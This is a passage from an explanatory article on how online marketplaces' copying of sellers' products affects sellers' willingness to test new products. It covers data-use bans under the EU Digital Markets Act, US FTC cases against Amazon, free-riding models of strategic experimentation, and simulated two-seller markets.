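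With a discount factor of 0.9, the right delay is about 14 periods in the market for hits and just under two in the middling market. If a regulator imposed 14 periods on both, 68% of sellers in the middling market would test, fewer than with no rule. If it imposed two on both, the share testing in the market for hits would stay at 59%, because the platform would make up for the delay by copying more of the hits.

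Madsen and Vellodi prove that a data patent is always better than a permanent ban if it is long enough, and that a short one is better than no rule under several common patterns of demand. In theory, a regulator could do better still by immediately giving the platform data on the most successful products and permanently withholding the rest. The platform would then have good products to copy, so it would have less reason to copy others. They treat this policy as a benchmark because it would be very hard to enforce.

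All of these results rely on the platform keeping its word about how much it copies. Madsen and Vellodi argue that it could commit to a total budget for copying instead of making promises about individual products. With 1,000 potential sellers in the market for hits and no regulation, 589 would test and the platform would announce a budget for about 30 copies. It would be free to copy any product, but would choose hits. A single budget is easier to check than 589 separate promises, but sellers would need to see it and believe that the platform won't increase it after a good year.

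Madsen and Vellodi's main results also assume fixed commissions. When they relax this assumption, a rule that makes additional copying less profitable leads the platform to raise its commission instead. A ban makes additional copying less profitable in the market for hits, so sellers there could lose part of their gain to a higher commission, though it is unclear how much. Madsen and Vellodi point to the same stable fees as Choi and colleagues, and take them as a sign that platforms wouldn't change their commissions much in response to a new rule.

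### The law in late 2026

Article 6(2) of the European Union's Digital Markets Act bars the large platforms it calls gatekeepers from using non-public data from their business users to compete with those users. The European Commission named Amazon's marketplace as a gatekeeper service in 2023. The ban is permanent for every product and the same in every category, so in Madsen and Vellodi's model it would encourage sellers to test new products in some categories and discourage them in others. Platforms may still use public reviews and sales ranks.

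Colangelo (2024) opposes the ban, partly because it covers more than copying. A platform that used sellers' data to guide its general business decisions would also break the rule, and Colangelo thinks such uses need a separate analysis. He also considers the harm to competition questionable. His position has some support in the models, where a ban can backfire, but in some of the modeled markets the use of data clearly reduces testing.

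To settle an EU antitrust case, Amazon had already offered in 2022 to stop using non-public seller data for five years, and the Commission accepted its commitments on 20 December that year. The pledge lasts until about the end of 2027, so it should still be in force. Unlike a data patent, it doesn't restart with each new product, so a trailer launched in November 2027 would get only weeks of protection. The Digital Markets Act has no such end date, so the expiry should matter little as long as Amazon remains a gatekeeper.

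Amazon had also offered to share marketplace data with sellers, but the final commitments left this out. Choi and colleagues suggest that sellers may not have wanted it, because their rivals would have seen the data too. If a seller has just paid for a successful test, a rival who sees the sales figures could harm it as much as the platform could.

The Digital Markets Act also bans self-preferencing, or ranking the platform's own products above those of competitors. This limits how many sales the platform's copy can take, whereas a data ban makes it harder for the platform to choose what to copy. Choi and colleagues show that a platform could use its ranking in place of a filter, by launching a copy of every good product and leaving the original a share of the exposure. That would give sellers a similar incentive to test, but the platform would have to pay for many more copies.

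The European Commission has begun to enforce the ranking rule. In *Case DMA.100193* (2026), dated 23 July, it found that Google Search favours Google's own shopping, flight, train and lodging services in its rankings. Rijo (2026), in *Explaining self-preferencing*, reports a fine of €890 million. The case concerns a search engine, so it doesn't settle how the rule applies to a marketplace's own brands, or how the Commission would prove that a platform had misused sellers' data.

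The main US case is about prices. According to Action Network's *Tell the FTC and Your State Attorney General*, a campaign page that supports the lawsuit, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) alleges that Amazon penalises sellers who charge less elsewhere by pushing their products down in search results or removing prominent purchase buttons. If the allegation is true, Amazon ties exposure to outside prices, much like the off-platform-price algorithm in Bar-Isaac and Shelegia's model. A seller who wanted to try a trailer at a lower price on its own website would risk losing its visitors on Amazon. An FTC win on these grounds wouldn't stop Amazon from copying the trailer.

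No court has yet ruled on the allegations at trial. On 16 October 2026, Amazon asked the judge to dismiss part of the case. That month, Law360's *Scheduling 'Cascade' Hangs Over Amazon's FTC, Calif. Trials* reported a dispute over whether the trial could start in late March, because a related California trial was likely to be late. At the end of November, *Price Fixing* (Rhodes, 2026) still gave the trial date as 29 March 2027, in Seattle, without a jury.

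In a newer lawsuit, the FTC and 22 states accuse Amazon of secretly overcharging advertisers by more than $20 billion through the way it set advertising prices, according to Law360's *FTC, AGs Say Amazon Pocketed $20B With Fraudulent Auctions*. This case bears more directly on the cost of a test, because sellers often have to buy ads to attract the first visitors to an untested product. If the accusation is correct, they have been paying too much to test demand.

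## Several sellers who learn from one another's tests

In Seo and colleagues' single-seller model, only the platform can follow up on a successful test. On a real marketplace, rival sellers can also learn from the result, and if they offer something similar, they split the buyers with the seller who ran the test. Some marketplaces and data companies sell reports on competitors' markets. Arcan Nalca of Queen's University in Ontario has studied this service.

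### Why each seller would rather go second

Suppose two sellers could both offer the risky product B, which costs 120 to test and has a 0.2 chance of earning 200 per period. The platform doesn't copy products or charge a commission, and the discount factor is 0.9. B is in demand either for both sellers or for neither. Each must pay 120 to develop its own version, even if the other has already shown that B sells. If both offer it, they split the income and each earns 100 per period, which has a present value of 1,000.

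- A seller who tests first has B to itself for one period and then shares it. This is worth −120 + 0.2 × (200 + 0.9 × 1,000) = 100.
- A seller who waits, and follows one period later only if B succeeds, gets 0.2 × 0.9 × (1,000 − 120) = 158.
- If both test at once, each gets −120 + 0.2 × 1,000 = 80.

The follower does best because it pays the 120 only when it knows that B sells. The next table compares this case with a market big enough for each seller to earn the full 200.

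| | Sellers split the income | Room for both |
|---|---|---|
| Value of testing first | 100 | 280 |
| Value of following a success | 158 | 338 |
| Value of testing together | 80 | 280 |
| Chance that each seller tests in a given period | 14% | 32% |
| Average wait before anyone tests | 2.9 periods | 0.8 periods |

The last two rows assume that the sellers behave alike, so neither can count on the other to go first. Each tests with a probability that leaves the other indifferent between testing and waiting. Free information alone causes some delay, and crowding makes the delay more than three times as long.

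Economists call this kind of standoff a war of attrition. In *Learning and payoff externalities in an investment game*, Margaria (2020) finds that when the second to invest has an advantage, two investors who learn from each other can end up in one. Differences between sellers can help end it. In the model in *Experimentation, Patents, and Innovation*, by Acemoglu, Bimpikis and Ozdaglar, each firm privately knows its own chance of success, and the better a firm's prospects, the sooner it experiments.

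A seller who expects a rival to follow also needs more protection from the platform. If the rival will take half of the income from the second period on, testing B is worthwhile only if the copying delay is at least seven periods, compared with four for a lone seller.

### Ten sellers may test no more than one

*Strategic Experimentation* (Bolton and Harris, 1999) extended the bandit problem to many players who face the same options and learn from one another's choices. Information is then a public good, and players free-ride by letting others produce it.

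Keller, Rady and Cripps (2004), in *Strategic Experimentation with Exponential Bandits*, calculate how much testing is lost. Each player divides its effort between a safe option and a risky one, which is either good for everyone or bad for everyone. Only a good risky option ever pays, and it does so at random times, so the first payment proves that the option is good. Until then, everyone grows more pessimistic. Players don't compete for income, so the model describes a market with room for every seller.

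Suppose a good risky option earns twice as much as the safe one on average and pays out about once every five periods, with a discount factor of 0.9. By Keller and colleagues' formula, a lone player gives up when it thinks the chance that the option is good has fallen to 26%. Two players who cooperated would continue until the chance fell to 17%, and ten would continue until it fell to 5%, because more of them would benefit from a success. But if the players act in their own interests and behave alike, they stop at 26% however many there are, so ten players give up after the same total amount of unsuccessful testing as one would.

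Keller and colleagues also find equilibria in which players take turns testing. The more evenly they share the work, the faster they learn. *Overcoming Free-Riding in Bandit Games* (2019) lets players react to one another's past behaviour, so they can punish free-riders. According to Hoelzemann and Klein, in *Bandits in the lab* (2021), when players can react this way, the best outcome in Keller and colleagues' setting is for everyone to test at full effort until the point where a lone player would stop. They learn faster, but still stop too early.

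A player can also have reason to test more now to bring forward the time when others will produce useful information, which Bolton and Harris call the encouragement effect. The effect is absent from Keller and colleagues' model, and from the example with B, because a single success reveals everything, leaving the pioneer nothing to learn from others. It could matter for real sellers, who learn about demand gradually. Li (2021), in *Strategic Exploration for Innovation*, finds that shared knowledge can substantially reduce free-riding when it speeds up later innovations.

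Hoelzemann and Klein had people play Keller and colleagues' game in a laboratory. In some groups the risky option had the same quality for every member, so they could learn from one another, while in others each member's option was independent. People tested less when they could learn from others, particularly at the beliefs where the theory predicts free-riding, yet they earned more. Often one person tested alone while the rest waited. Boyce, Bruner and McKee (2016), in *Strategic Experimentation in the Lab*, also found that players held back to free-ride, on top of a general tendency to test too little. Players in these experiments did not have to share the income from a success, as sellers of the same product do, so sellers may have even more reason to wait.

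If a seller can see which products a rival offers but not how well they sell, the rival may keep offering a product to make it look successful. The seller then tries the product too, and the rival learns from that. *Strategic Experimentation with Private Payoffs* (2025) finds that, under these conditions, equilibrium testing is never too low but can be too high. Hiding sales ranks might therefore make sellers less likely to wait for one another's tests, although they would also repeat more of one another's failures.

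### Why the index no longer gives the answer

The Gittins index requires that a product stay the same while the seller offers something else. This condition fails when there are rivals, because a seller who leaves the safe product A to test B may return to find someone else selling A. In *Strategic Experimentation with Congestion*, Thomas (2021) studies two players who share a safe option that only one of them can use at a time. The presence of a rival gives each player an extra reason to occupy the safe option.

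A rival's success can also limit how long a seller has to profit from a product it hasn't yet developed. Suppose the copying delay is eight periods and a specialist has just found that B sells, which leaves seven periods before the platform copies it. A second seller, the generalist, could develop B for 200 and take half of the income. It could also test A, which only it can make. The index of A is 77.6 and the index of a half share in B is 61.7, so the generalist would test A first under the index rule.

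The generalist does better by joining B now and testing A afterwards, which is worth 554, than by testing A first, which is worth 500. After seven periods, A will still be available but B will not. A lone seller never faces this choice, because it starts every countdown itself.

### Simulating two sellers

Because the index fails, Seo and colleagues simulate their version with several sellers. The platform sets one copying delay for all products. Two sellers then choose which product, if any, to offer in each period. Each seller can see the other's test results but not the other's development costs.

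The sellers learn by deep Q-learning, in which a neural network estimates the value of each choice in each situation and improves its estimates by trial and error. For each delay, Seo and colleagues look for an equilibrium as follows:

1. They train both sellers at the same time, each trying to maximize its own income.
2. They hold one seller's behaviour fixed and train the other to do as well as it can against it, then do the same with the roles reversed.
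3. If neither seller gains more than 0.33 by changing its behaviour, they accept the result as an approximate equilibrium. Otherwise they return to the first step.

This gain is called regret. The sellers may settle into different equilibria, so Seo and colleagues repeat the training from several random starting points and report the range of outcomes. Their results come from 4,000 simulations of the trained sellers.

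They build four markets by drawing each product's incomes and odds from short lists, then adjusting the development costs. When neither seller copies the other, the two prefer the same product in the first two markets and different products in the other two.

| Market | Platform's best copying delay | What happens at that delay |
|---|---|---|
| One popular product | About 2 | Both sellers still crowd into it |
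| One popular product with a high cost and a high reward | About 5 | One seller develops it and the other tries something else |
| Two specialists | About 2 | Each stays in its own niche |
| A specialist and a generalist | About 11 | The generalist has more reason to leave the specialist's niche alone |

### What the sellers do in each market

In the first market, the popular product attracts both sellers even if they can sell it for only two periods, so the platform has little reason to wait before copying it. Welfare is highest with a delay of eight periods, because sellers then have more reason to try riskier or less popular products. The platform would also gain from those discoveries, but less than it would lose by waiting to copy the popular product. Seo and colleagues think regulation might help in this case.

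In the second market, a successful popular product earns 500 more per period but costs more to develop. If the platform copied the product too early, neither seller could recover the development cost, so neither would develop it and the platform would have nothing to copy. If the platform waits about five periods, one seller can afford to develop the product. The prospect of copying still discourages the other seller from joining, so that seller looks for another product. The platform's interests are closer to buyers' interests here than in the first market.

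In the third market, neither specialist can follow the other because entering the other's niche would cost too much. Early copying moves income from the sellers to the platform but hardly changes what the sellers test.

In the fourth market, the generalist can make the specialist's product but would rather make its own. When the platform copies early, the generalist instead moves into the specialist's niche first, to earn what it can before the platform enters, and leaves its own product for later. The same happens in the example with A and B. Without copying, the generalist tests A first, because that is worth 835, compared with 800 for joining B. When the platform copies after a delay of eight periods, the generalist joins B instead.

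This leaves the specialist with much less reason to test. With a delay of eight periods, testing B is worth 108 to a specialist with no rival, but only 14 if the generalist will follow a success. Buyers also lose variety, because two sellers offer B while nobody offers A. A longer delay removes the generalist's reason to hurry, and in the example the generalist goes back to testing A first when the delay exceeds about 23 periods. In the simulated market, which has different products and costs, the platform does best with a delay of about 11 periods.

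Seo and colleagues compare the generalist with the Android developers who faced the threat of Google's entry. Those developers shifted effort to their other apps, so their behaviour is not evidence that early copying drives sellers into one another's niches.

### How much the simulation can show

In the simulation, the same copying delay can spread sellers out in one market and crowd them together in another. The generalist's behaviour also appears in the hand calculation, so it is probably not an accident of the training. The best delays are less informative because Seo and colleagues chose the development costs to produce each type of market, and different costs could lead to different delays.

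The test for equilibrium is also weaker than it looks, because a low regret means only that further training didn't produce a better plan, and one may still exist. The gain of 0.33 is tiny next to incomes of 75 to 200 per period, unless the training used rescaled incomes. During the joint training, each seller also made at least a quarter of its choices at random, so its rival learned to respond to some behaviour that no sensible seller would choose.

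If a given delay has several equilibria, the platform can't choose which one the sellers reach, so a delay that is best on average could turn out badly.

Seo and colleagues suggest that each simulated seller can represent a group of similar sellers. However, members of a group would also wait for one another to test. If Keller and colleagues' result applies, a group of ten specialists might together test no more than a single specialist would, and one whose test succeeded would have to share its niche with the other nine.

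### Favouring the seller who went first

Acemoglu and colleagues propose that a firm should pay when it copies another firm's success. In their basic model, each of two firms has its own project, and both projects have the same chance of success. A firm can try its project, copy the other's success or wait, and it can't change course after acting. Suppose each project has a 0.2 chance of success, and a success is worth 100 to a firm if only that firm has it, or 70 to each firm if both do. If the firms behave alike, waiting reduces their combined expected profit from 44 to 28.

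A payment of between 40 and 50 from the copier to the pioneer removes the delay, because it makes going first worthwhile and the other firm still does better by copying a success than by trying its own project. A subsidy for testing can't reliably do the same, since a small one leaves the delay in place and a large one can lead both firms to test at once.

A ranking rule could have a similar effect by giving more exposure to the seller who tested a product first. Neither Acemoglu and colleagues nor Seo and colleagues model such a rule, so its effects here are inferred from the two-seller example. The table assumes that sales follow exposure and that sellers who test at the same time still split the income evenly, which is worth 80 to each.

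| First seller's share of sales once a rival follows | Value of testing first | Value of following |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | 64 | 194 |
| 50% | 100 | 158 |
| 60% | 136 | 122 |
| 75% | 190 | 68 |

Testing first becomes better than following at a share of about 58%. A share of 60% raises each seller's chance of testing in a given period from 14% to 47%. Above about 72%, a seller would rather test at the same time as its rival than follow it, so both pay 120 to learn the same thing. Das and Klein (2024), in *Do Stronger Patents Lead to Faster Innovation?*, find a similar limit in a race between two firms, where the expected time to a breakthrough is shortest when patent protection is of intermediate strength.

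Rankings based on past sales favour the first seller, who has a sales record by the time rivals arrive. Boosting every new listing weakens this advantage, because a copy of last month's successful trailer is also a new listing. To encourage tests, a platform would need to boost only products that are new to the marketplace, so it would have to decide when two listings are the same product. It would also have to limit the first seller's advantage, or buyers might never see a rival's better or cheaper trailer.
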